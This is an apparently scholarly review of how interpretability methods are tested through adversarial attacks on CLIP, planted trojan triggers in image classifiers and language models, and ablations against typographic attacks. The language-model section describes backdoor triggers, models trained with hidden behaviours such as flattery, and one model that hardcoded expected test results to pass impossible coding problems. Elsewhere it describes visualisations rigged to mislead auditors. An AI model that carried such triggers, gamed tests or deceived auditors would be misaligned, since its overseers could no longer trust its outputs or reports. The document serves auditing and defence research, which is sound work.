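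A rival explanation is that models rely on patterns that do predict the right class but that people can't see and small changes can destroy. If so, an adversarial image contains real but fragile evidence for the wrong answer. Both mechanisms probably contribute, but none of these studies can show how much each matters in a large model. An attack with recognisable objects depends only on the weaker claim that some nameable concept pushes the attacked model towards the wrong class.

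### What a CLIP neuron adds to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues studied ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP. The model cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. It also keeps a class token, from which it computes the image embedding. Attention heads move information between tokens. The attention layers alternate with layers of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to a token, scaled by the neuron's activation on that token.

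It is hard to measure what one neuron contributes. The part of its effect that goes straight to the output is close to constant across images. Replacing its activation with an average captures its whole effect (the indirect effect), but other neurons often compensate for the change. The researchers therefore followed one route only, from the neuron through the later attention heads to the class token and on to the embedding. They call this the second-order effect:

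$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_{n,i}(I)\, a_{h,i}(I)\big)\,\big(P\, W_h\, w_n\big)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $p_{n,i}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $i$, and $a_{h,i}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives that token. The neuron adds the vector $w_n$, the head transforms it with the matrix $W_h$, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and text share. The sum runs over all heads in later layers, and only the first bracket depends on the image.

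Each neuron turned out to matter for fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers replaced its second-order effect with an average on all the others, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. They also found that a neuron's effect points roughly the same way whatever the image, so that

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction, $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image, and $b_n$ is a constant. In layer 9, this single direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation, compared with 11.0% for indirect effects. Less than half may sound poor, but using the approximation in place of the real effects barely reduced accuracy.

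Since $r_n$ lies in the shared space, the researchers could describe it in words. They took a list of 30,000 common English words $t_j$ and approximated the direction as a weighted sum of their text embeddings $M(t_j)$:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\, M(t_j)$$

An algorithm picks the word that best matches the direction, computes the weights, then picks the word that best matches what is left over, and repeats. Only a few of the weights $\gamma_{n,j}$ are nonzero. For neuron 2914, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed cars and boats.

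These word lists describe what a unit contributes, while most of the descriptions used in earlier attacks describe what activates it. The lists are long, however, because the researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to bring the model's accuracy close to its original level. With 30,000 words to choose from in a space of 512 dimensions, 128 can approximate many directions quite well, and some will only correct errors left by the others. The accuracy test is therefore better evidence for the sum of the words than for any single word.

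*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) analyzes another type of CLIP model in finer units, each pairing a neuron with an attention head. Some of these pairs look less polysemantic than whole neurons, but others still mix concepts.

### From word lists to pictures

Suppose the aim is to make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the text embedding of "dog" from that of "deer". The result, $v$, is the direction that favours "deer".
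2. Choose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions $r_n$ have the largest dot product with $v$, whether positive or negative.
3. Give each word $j$ a contribution score, $s_j = \sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\,(v \cdot r_n)$, and keep the top 25 words, leaving out synonyms of "deer".
4. Ask the language model Llama 3 for 50 short image descriptions that mention a dog, use as many of the words as possible, and don't mention deer.
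5. Pick ten suitable descriptions at random and have an image generator draw ten pictures of each.

To see how the score works, take a word with a weight of 0.5 in a neuron whose dot product with $v$ is 0.4. This adds 0.20. If the same word has a weight of −0.2 in a neuron whose dot product is −0.3, that adds another 0.06, because the word opposes a direction that itself opposes "deer". The total is 0.26. (These numbers are invented.)

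The researchers then removed by hand any picture that contained a deer or lacked a dog. CLIP had to choose between only the two classes. The process doesn't optimise the pictures against CLIP's answers, which rules out the hidden patterns that were a worry with the synthetic patches.

### Results against the three controls

Gandelsman and colleagues ran each attack three times. The table gives the average number of images per 100 that fooled CLIP.

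| What the image shows → CLIP's wrong answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The second-order method did best on all five tasks, averaging 9.7 per 100, against about 2 each for indirect effects and similar words, and 0.6 for random neurons. With only three runs per task, some of the gaps are uncertain. For birds and frogs, the standard deviations were 4.5 for the second-order method and 2.9 for similar words, so a difference of 3 could easily be chance. The result for dogs and deer is much more certain, with a standard deviation of only 0.5.

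The random-neuron control repeats the process with 100 neurons chosen at random. This control is essential because the descriptions ask for as many unusual objects as possible. Its near-zero results rule out the possibility that odd, cluttered scenes are enough to fool CLIP, or that the image generator draws dogs too badly for CLIP to recognise them.

In the indirect-effects control, the researchers built the word lists from each neuron's whole effect. This control rules out the possibility that any analysis of CLIP's neurons would have worked equally well. It is the most relevant control for choosing between interpretation methods because it compares two ways of describing neurons.

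The similar-words control uses the words whose text embeddings lie closest to $v$, without any information about neurons. It addresses the problem with CLIP's typographic attacks, where searching through class names worked well without any knowledge of the neurons. Here, using the neurons seems to have produced better words than using the text encoder alone.

The control may be too weak, though. The words closest to the "truck" direction are probably other words for trucks, which the filter and the instructions to Llama 3 exclude. The remaining words could be abstract or hard to draw, so the neuron lists might have done better because they contained more words that an image generator can use. A stronger control, like the one in *DASH*, would ask a language model for drawable things that might make a dog look like a deer.

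A tougher control would also help to separate accidental overlap from ordinary association. If the list for "deer" contained forest plants, the attack would work because CLIP associates forests with deer, as people do. This would still be a weakness in CLIP, but a less surprising one that people could think of without looking inside the model. Ships mistaken for trucks are better evidence of accidental overlap, because none of the controls succeeded.

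The researchers also made maps showing which parts of an image contributed to the wrong answer. In the published examples, the added objects contributed most and the real subject least, which supports the choice of words. The paper reports no test with the chosen neurons ablated. Such a test would be hard to interpret because other neurons tend to compensate.

### Success rates as a measure of interpretation methods

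Most of the images failed to fool CLIP. Excluding dogs and deer, an average of 6.5 per 100 succeeded, even though CLIP had only two classes to choose from. The method is much weaker than writing "trash" on a photograph, and is interesting because of how it compares with the controls.

The rates could be low even if the neuron descriptions are good. Llama 3 can leave out some of the words, and the image generator can leave out objects it was supposed to draw. Gandelsman and colleagues also point out that neurons influence one another, so a neuron that pushes towards one class may stay inactive when another pushes towards a different one. The researchers also filtered the images by hand, but they don't report how many they removed for each method, or whether the person sorting them knew which method had produced them. If one method produced more unusable images than another, its count out of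 100 would be lower for reasons unrelated to CLIP.

Gandelsman and colleagues propose using attacks like theirs to measure interpretation techniques, reasoning that better understanding should lead to better attacks. This is a good way to compare methods on the same model, with the same classes and image generator. The contrast between second-order and indirect effects is such a comparison and gives a practical reason to prefer one analysis to the other.

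The measure makes less sense as an absolute score, because a perfect interpretation of a model with no confusing overlaps would produce no successful attacks. The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of method, since the same technique scored 22.7 on one pair and 5.3 on another. The measure also favours descriptions that are easy to draw, so a correct description of a neuron that detects blur or camera angle would score poorly. Anyone who adopts it should use many more than five pairs of classes and sort the images without knowing where they came from.

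### Finding CLIP's errors with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should make overlaps easier to see. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that CLIP's original units are polysemantic, judging by the images that activate them most, while individual SAE latents respond to blond hair, land or water backgrounds, or written text. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE concepts to look for biases in models built on CLIP's embeddings.

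Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for errors systematically. They trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the class token after CLIP's last block. For each image and class name, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the similarity $y$ between the two:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the latent's activation, and $R_j$ approximates how much $y$ would fall if the latent were zero. Switching off latents in order of $R_j$ reduced the similarity much faster than switching them off at random, so the estimates are reasonably good evidence of what the latents contribute.

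The researchers first measured how much each latent normally contributes to a class, using about 200 images of that class. Then they looked at images of other things that scored highly for the class and flagged any latent whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. For example, if a latent normally contributes 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, a contribution of 0.030 is five standard deviations above its usual level. Finally, they reviewed the flagged latents by hand and sorted the errors into four types.

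To find out what caused the errors, they rewrote the class names with more detail and put them into sentences such as "an image of a…". The last column shows how much this raised the probability that CLIP scores a real member of the class higher than a misleading image.

| Type of error | Cases found | Change with better class descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 |
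| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

About two thirds of the cases come from the class names. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so when CLIP gives a picture of a building site a high score for "crane", the problem is the ambiguous name rather than an error in how CLIP processes the image. A better description partly fixes this. Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" create a similar problem. Better descriptions did not help with the spurious correlations, as expected if those errors come from what CLIP has learned about images. This difference makes the sorting of cases by cause more convincing than if it rested on review by eye alone.

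The findings also suggest checking Gandelsman and colleagues' method by repeating an attack with a longer class description, which would show whether the overlap is in the wording. Otherwise, an attacker who saw that pictures of machinery raise the score for "crane" might conclude that a neuron confuses birds with machines, when only the word is ambiguous.

The number of cases depends on the threshold and the manual review, so it is better evidence that these errors exist than of how common they are. The researchers also chose the misleading images because CLIP gave them high scores, so CLIP's poor performance on them partly reflects how they were selected. Comparisons between different class descriptions are still informative.

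Other studies use learned concepts to predict or remove errors. *FailSAE* (2026) reports that SAE latents can accurately predict when a vision-language model will fail. But a latent that responds to blurred photographs, for example, can predict failures without causing them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tests causes more directly. It uses a different method to split CLIP's embeddings into 50 concepts, then removes the ones that represent backgrounds. Removing them improved accuracy for the worst-performing group by 22.6% on Waterbirds, a dataset in which some birds appear against the wrong habitat. CLIP's answers must therefore have depended partly on the background.

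In one test, Dreyer and colleagues used descriptions of latents to choose how to change the input images. They trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP. Two of the most influential latents for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink colouring. If the classifier relied on that colour, reddening the images should make it miss more cancers. When they reddened the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

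The researchers then trained a second classifier on embeddings with random shifts added along the "red" direction. Reddening the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 for the original classifier. The change in both directions and the success of a remedy aimed at this one feature are strong evidence that the original classifier used redness as a shortcut. The reddening was drastic, though, since it doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum. Repeating the test with green and blue would show how much of the drop came from redness and how much from distorting the colours in general.

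## Finding planted faults whose trigger is known

The researchers described so far looked for faults that models happened to have, so even when an attack worked, they had no known correct explanation to check theirs against. The traffic light that made a model mistake a bee for a fly, for example, may have worked because of its coloured circles or its dark casing. One way to solve this problem is to plant a fault, called a trojan, by training a model to give a known wrong output in response to a known trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger then studies the model and tries to identify it, and their answer can be checked against the actual trigger.

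### Twelve trojans in one image classifier

Casper and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They took a ResNet-50 and trained it for two more passes through ImageNet, after giving a small share of the images wrong labels. The triggers were of three types:

- For patch triggers, they pasted a small picture into 1 in every 3,000 images at a random position. They blurred its edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for sharp ones.
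- For style triggers, they redrew 1 in every 3,000 images in the style of another picture.
- For natural-object triggers, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained a certain object, about 1 in every 1,500.

| Type | Trigger | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star, on wallets only | orangutan | 98.0% |
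| Patch | Strawberry, on red wolves only | goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jelly beans, on piggy banks only | ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain, on ladles only | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural object | Fork | cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural object | Apple | bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural object | Sandwich | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural object | Donut | spoonbill | 42.8% |

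Four of the triggers each work only on images of one class. To train the network to respond to these triggers only on that class, the researchers also added them to images of other classes and left the labels correct. Together, the twelve trojans reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

The natural-object triggers work much less reliably, probably because forks vary more between photographs than a pasted emoji does. They are also the most realistic, because the network learned to associate forks with cicadas in the same way that any ImageNet classifier learns to associate forks with food.

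### The human trial

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that synthesise or select images to show what pushes the network towards a class. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Three used adversarial patches, one by optimising pixels directly and two by using an image generator, as in the 2021 work on coloured balls. The last two were SNAFUE, which searches for natural images, and TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers.

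Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options with similar colours or meanings, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The best reached 49%. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, the share $k$ of cases in which they recognised it follows from

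$$k + 0.125\,(1 - k) = 0.49$$

which gives about 42%. The two generator-based patch methods, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation did best. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualisation that build the image from waves (the Fourier versions) did worst. The group that saw everything scored highest of all, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Style triggers defeated every method.

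With 100 people per group, the standard error for one method on one trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that people can pick the right option without understanding the pictures. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR, whose pictures were close to random noise but may have looked slightly more like the right option than the wrong ones.

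A later experiment supports this suspicion. In a common test of whether people understand a unit, they see images that activate it strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but people scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. The trojan trial needs a similar control, using pictures made from a copy of the network that has no trojans. If people chose "fork" for such pictures 20% of the time, 20% would be the right baseline for that question.

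Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions by matching each picture to the options. People did better and were more consistent, so the researchers recommend human trials for now. A current vision-language model might do better than CLIP, which dates from 2021.

### Internal neurons and the output neuron

The result most relevant to descriptions of units is that feature visualisations of internal neurons helped people less than visualisations of the output neuron for the target class, such as "bullfrog". The researchers synthesised images that activate the output neuron, and separately visualised ten neurons from the layer just before the output, chosen because they strongly support the target class.

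Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. A network usually recognises something like a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so the trigger may not show up in any single one. Examining many neurons also turns up many features unrelated to the trigger. Both reasons suggest that someone could describe all ten neurons correctly and still not find the fault.

The way they chose the neurons may be a third reason. They ran validation images through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target's score most on average. Since the last layer is linear, doubling the activation $a_i$ of neuron $i$ raises the score of class $c$ by $w_{c,i}\,a_i$. In an invented example, a neuron that detects only smiley emojis has a weight of 2 on "bullfrog" and an activation of 10 when an emoji is present. If 1 validation image in 10,000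 contains an emoji, the average rise is 0.002. A neuron for wet green skin, with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.4, gives an average rise of 0.2. The procedure therefore favours neurons that detect ordinary properties of bullfrogs over any neuron that specialises in the trigger.

Some runs for internal neurons also failed and produced grey images. The result is good evidence that this way of inspecting neurons doesn't find trojans, but weaker evidence that internal neurons can't reveal them. Now that the triggers are public, someone could visualise the neurons that respond most strongly to each one and see whether people recognise the trigger.

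### Whether feature visualisations can be trusted

Two of the four versions of feature visualisation aimed to activate the output neuron and differed mainly in how they represented the image. The Fourier version was among the worst methods in the trial, while the version that used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position was among the best. The way the image is represented evidently has a large effect on what a person can learn from it.

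Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely wrong. They built a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut when someone visualises it. It combines a feather unit $F$, a donut unit $D$, and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

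With a large constant $k$, a photograph switches off the first term and a synthesised image switches off the second. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) presents a similar deception that doesn't change the network's architecture. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on visualisations of a model whose developer might want to hide something.

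Most developers have no such intention, so the tests on an unaltered InceptionV1 matter more. Geirhos and colleagues compared how the network processes photographs and a visualisation of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations were about as different as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The mismatch extended beyond simple textures, where some difference would be harmless, to layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

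They also proved that a unit's highest and lowest points say little about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a person knows the inputs that activate a unit $f$ most and least, and both activation values. For any rule that predicts the unit's other activations, there is a unit with the same two extremes on which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Guessing the midpoint every time does no worse than that. This holds even for units in trained neural networks, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't show that real units are usually so hard to predict.

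Studies with people suggest that visualisations carry some information, though often less than simpler aids. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants who saw synthesised images picked the more strongly activating of two photographs 82% of the time, but natural example images helped them more. The control by Colin and colleagues suggests that participants got some of those answers by elimination. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and Borowski gave people a harder task, judging which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. Visualisations raised their accuracy from 60% to 68%, no better than simple alternatives did. This task is closer to designing an adversarial input, because people have to predict the effect of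 changing the picture.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied to the criticism with a stricter form of feature visualisation, whose images cause activations more like those of natural photographs. This answers the objection about processing, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find the images useful.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm. The attacks with pasted objects are mostly consistent with this advice. Researchers used the activation atlas only to form the idea that a baseball might make a model classify a grey whale as a shark, then tested it with a photograph of a real baseball. A misleading visualisation would waste an attempt, but the final test doesn't depend on it.

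### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition ended in March 2024, and one challenge was to beat the 49% record with new pictures or captions for the twelve trojans. Yun and colleagues beat it by improving one of the generator-based patch methods. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists Moore and colleagues second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. More natural activations evidently weren't enough to make the trigger recognisable. Tagade and Rumbelow think the ordinary features of the target class tended to crowd out the trojan.

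The other challenge was to name four secret natural-object triggers using any method. The network gave the intended wrong answer for 17.6% to 40.0% of images with these triggers. The table shows the guesses that Casper and colleagues reported, with the true trigger and the class it produces at the top.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
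|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Nobody could have worked out from general knowledge that a chair makes this network output "coho salmon", so the correct guesses are strong evidence that the methods found something real. Some of the wrong guesses may also identify real weaknesses. Boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. Pasting boxing gloves into an image might well push the network towards "punching bag", in which case SNAFUE found a weakness that nobody had planted. The benchmark counts that guess as a failure because only one answer is scored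 as correct.

Both entries that found all four secrets also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson turned the names of many concepts into directions in the network's activation space, measured how strongly each direction affected the target class, and looked for concepts that mattered in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary ImageNet model. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that only the trojaned network confused with the target. Comparing with a clean network is a sensible way to find a planted fault, but it won't work for a fault that the clean network also has.

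### Planted triggers and behaviours in language models

Unplanned triggers cause the same difficulty with text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a competition in which contestants received the outputs of planted trojans and had to recover the prompts that caused them. Finding some prompt that produced the output was much easier than finding the planted prompt, and the two kinds were hard to tell apart.

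Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used known triggers to separate the detection claim from the contribution claim. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models in which one three-word Latin-sounding phrase makes an English text continue in French and another makes it continue in German. They trained SAEs on the models' activations and looked for latents that fire on the trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests for a translation. The second comparison matters because a latent for "switch to French" would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They scored each latent by combining its precision $P$ (the share of its firings that are on the trigger) with its recall $R$ (the share of triggers on which it fires):

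$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, some latents detected the trigger with a perfect score of 1.0. They were found in the attention layers, in the neuron layers and in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add. But latents that detected the trigger didn't always cause the switch to French. In one SAE on an attention layer, the best latent detected the trigger perfectly, yet ablating the selected latents didn't reduce the switching at all, and forcing one on produced French for only 1% of ordinary prompts. In the residual stream, ablating the selected latents lowered the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and forcing one on produced French for 89% of ordinary prompts. A description such as "detects the French trigger" can therefore be correct for a latent that has no measurable effect on the output.

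An auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger, so the researchers also trained SAEs on text that never contained it. One latent made the model continue 91% of ordinary prompts in French, and another made it continue 93% in German. An auditor might find such latents and learn that the model can switch languages, but wouldn't learn from them which words trigger the switch. The researchers still used prompts containing the trigger to select and test latents, so the experiment was only partly blind.

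Other tests plant a general behaviour and ask an AI agent to discover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Giving it SAE latents helped little overall, while a tool that had the model continue many varied texts raised the rate to 58.0%. The latents did help with one behaviour, the bias against regulation, which the agent found in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but with other tools it found the bias in 14 or 15. SAEs did better in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), where they consistently helped an auditor guess a model's hidden knowledge, although the best methods there needed no access to the model's internals.

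One failure in "AuditBench" shows why a good description may not be enough to find a planted fault. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE latents clearly pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't think of the input that would have tested the description.

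### Easier and harder than natural faults

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because, as Casper and colleagues warn, poisoning tends to create a very strong association between trigger and answer. In language models, the training can also leave other clues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on a narrow topic and found that the topic showed up in their activations even on unrelated text. Such traces are less of a worry for the image benchmark, where the poisoned images made up a tiny part of ordinary training data.

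Finding a planted fault can depend as much on how it was planted as on the search method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that before drawing conclusions about tools, researchers should also check that a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities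 and natural-looking activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

Planted faults are harder to find than natural ones in one respect, though. Casper and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so a person can't guess that forks lead to "cicada". Natural errors more often connect related things, and someone searching for them can report any they find. In SNAFUE's larger experiments, natural patches worked far more often between similar classes than between clothing and traffic.

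Failure on the benchmark is therefore a bad sign for a tool that claims to find unknown triggers, especially strong ones like the smiley emoji. Failure on style triggers is weaker evidence against a tool, since most of the methods produce pictures of localised objects and people may not recognise a style in any case. Failure also doesn't refute descriptions of individual units, because a neuron can detect wet green skin even if nobody who sees its picture thinks of an emoji.

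## Switching off the components blamed for typographic attacks

Typographic attacks show that written words change CLIP's answers, but not which parts of the model carry the effect. Researchers can test a suspected neuron, latent or attention head by ablating it. If the model then recognises the object again, at least part of the effect was passing through that component. The finance neuron has not been tested this way, but researchers have since tested other parts of CLIP.

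### How to read an ablation

A component can respond to something without passing that information on to the rest of the model, as with some of the latents that detected the French trigger. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy image corruption. Restoring them did not improve the model's reconstruction of the image.

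An ablation may also change nothing because other components compensate for the ones removed. When the answer does change, the cause may be general damage to the model. To rule that out, researchers test the ablated model on clean inputs and also try ablating the same number of random components. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) used random ablations in models that transcribe documents. Ablating the heads identified as reading tables lowered one model's score by 0.903 on data not used to choose them, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.032.

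Most ablations recover only part of the lost accuracy, and the share is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the model would achieve if the written word had no influence.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an early test of this kind. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. The network's accuracy was 69.9% on images without misleading text and 58.8% on images with random names in the corner. The captioning system MILAN described 300 of 1,024 neurons as responding to text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, so $R$ is 4.9/11.1, or about 44%. Deleting neurons in a similar order but without regard to their descriptions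 gained less than 1 point, which is good evidence that the descriptions helped. However, the researchers used attacked images to decide how many neurons to delete. When they decided without those images, the gain was 3.1 points, which makes $R$ 28%.

### Suppressing text latents in the last layer

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues looked for SAE latents in ViT-B/32 that respond to written text. They added words to ImageNet photographs and selected the latents in the last layer whose average activation rose by more than 1. They also included any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these, which gave 495 latents out of 49,152. Suppressing them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points.

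The table compares the result with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui that trains a token to go before the class name in CLIP's text encoder. The three benchmarks contain images of objects with misleading words on them. Disentangling is the set of 180 photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues made.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
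| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The trained defence does about as well without identifying anything inside the image encoder, so the gain in accuracy alone is a weak reason to prefer the SAE interpretation. Suppressing 1% of the latents weakened the attack and did little other harm, and this selectivity is better evidence. Joseph and colleagues report no random-latent control for this task, but suppressing random latents hardly changed accuracy on two others, involving hair colour and bird backgrounds.

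Some of the 495 latents may have little to do with text. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart, so the second selection step could easily bring in latents with a different meaning. Also, everything that affects the image embedding has to pass through the last layer, so suppressing latents there can show how CLIP represents text at the end of processing, but not how earlier layers produced that representation.

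### Finding the heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the text further back through the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, at every layer of five CLIP models. The probes used the activations of the class token, which becomes the image embedding. One set predicted the object and another predicted the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the layers, while word accuracy was low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half and ended above 99%. Both tended to rise after attention layers and fall after layers of neurons, so the researchers searched only the attention heads.

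Choosing attention heads was sensible, but the architecture almost guaranteed that choice. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything the class token contains about a word elsewhere in the picture must have arrived through a head, even if neurons did most of the letter recognition.

To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. If $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$, the score is

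$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score highly. The next step filters out many such heads by testing each one's effect. Starting from the top of the ranking, the method ablates one head at a time and keeps the ablation only if accuracy on attacked images improves. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by one percentage point, or after ten ablations in a row fail to help. Each ablation removes only what the head adds to the class token.

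Accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points on the three benchmarks with real objects. It changed by less than 0.7 points on clean ImageNet images. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.7 points, on photographs of aircraft.

Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the added words and blurred them, which removes most of their meaning but leaves the parts of the object they cover hidden. Accuracy after blurring is therefore a fairer ceiling for judging the recovery than clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added words. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the gain from ablation as a share of the gain from blurring.

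| CLIP model | Heads ablated | Attacked | After ablation | After blurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 92% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 88% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 82% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 67% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 88% |

These shares are high for so few heads, but they may be slightly overstated, because the detector can miss words, which would lower the ceiling.

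A further experiment changed how the selected heads divided their attention between the class token and the picture. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so forcing more weight onto the class token leaves less for the picture. The attacks became weaker when the researchers shifted weight to the class token and stronger when they moved it back to the picture. General damage to the model would not easily explain changes in both directions.

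The ablated models also became much worse at identifying words. ViT-B's accuracy at choosing the word in a picture from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. This supports the claim that the heads carry text, but it also makes the defence unsuitable for anyone who needs CLIP to recognise writing. ViT-bigG still chose the right word 54.5% of the time, down from 74.8%, so plenty of information about text was still reaching its class token.

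### A dictionary for each head

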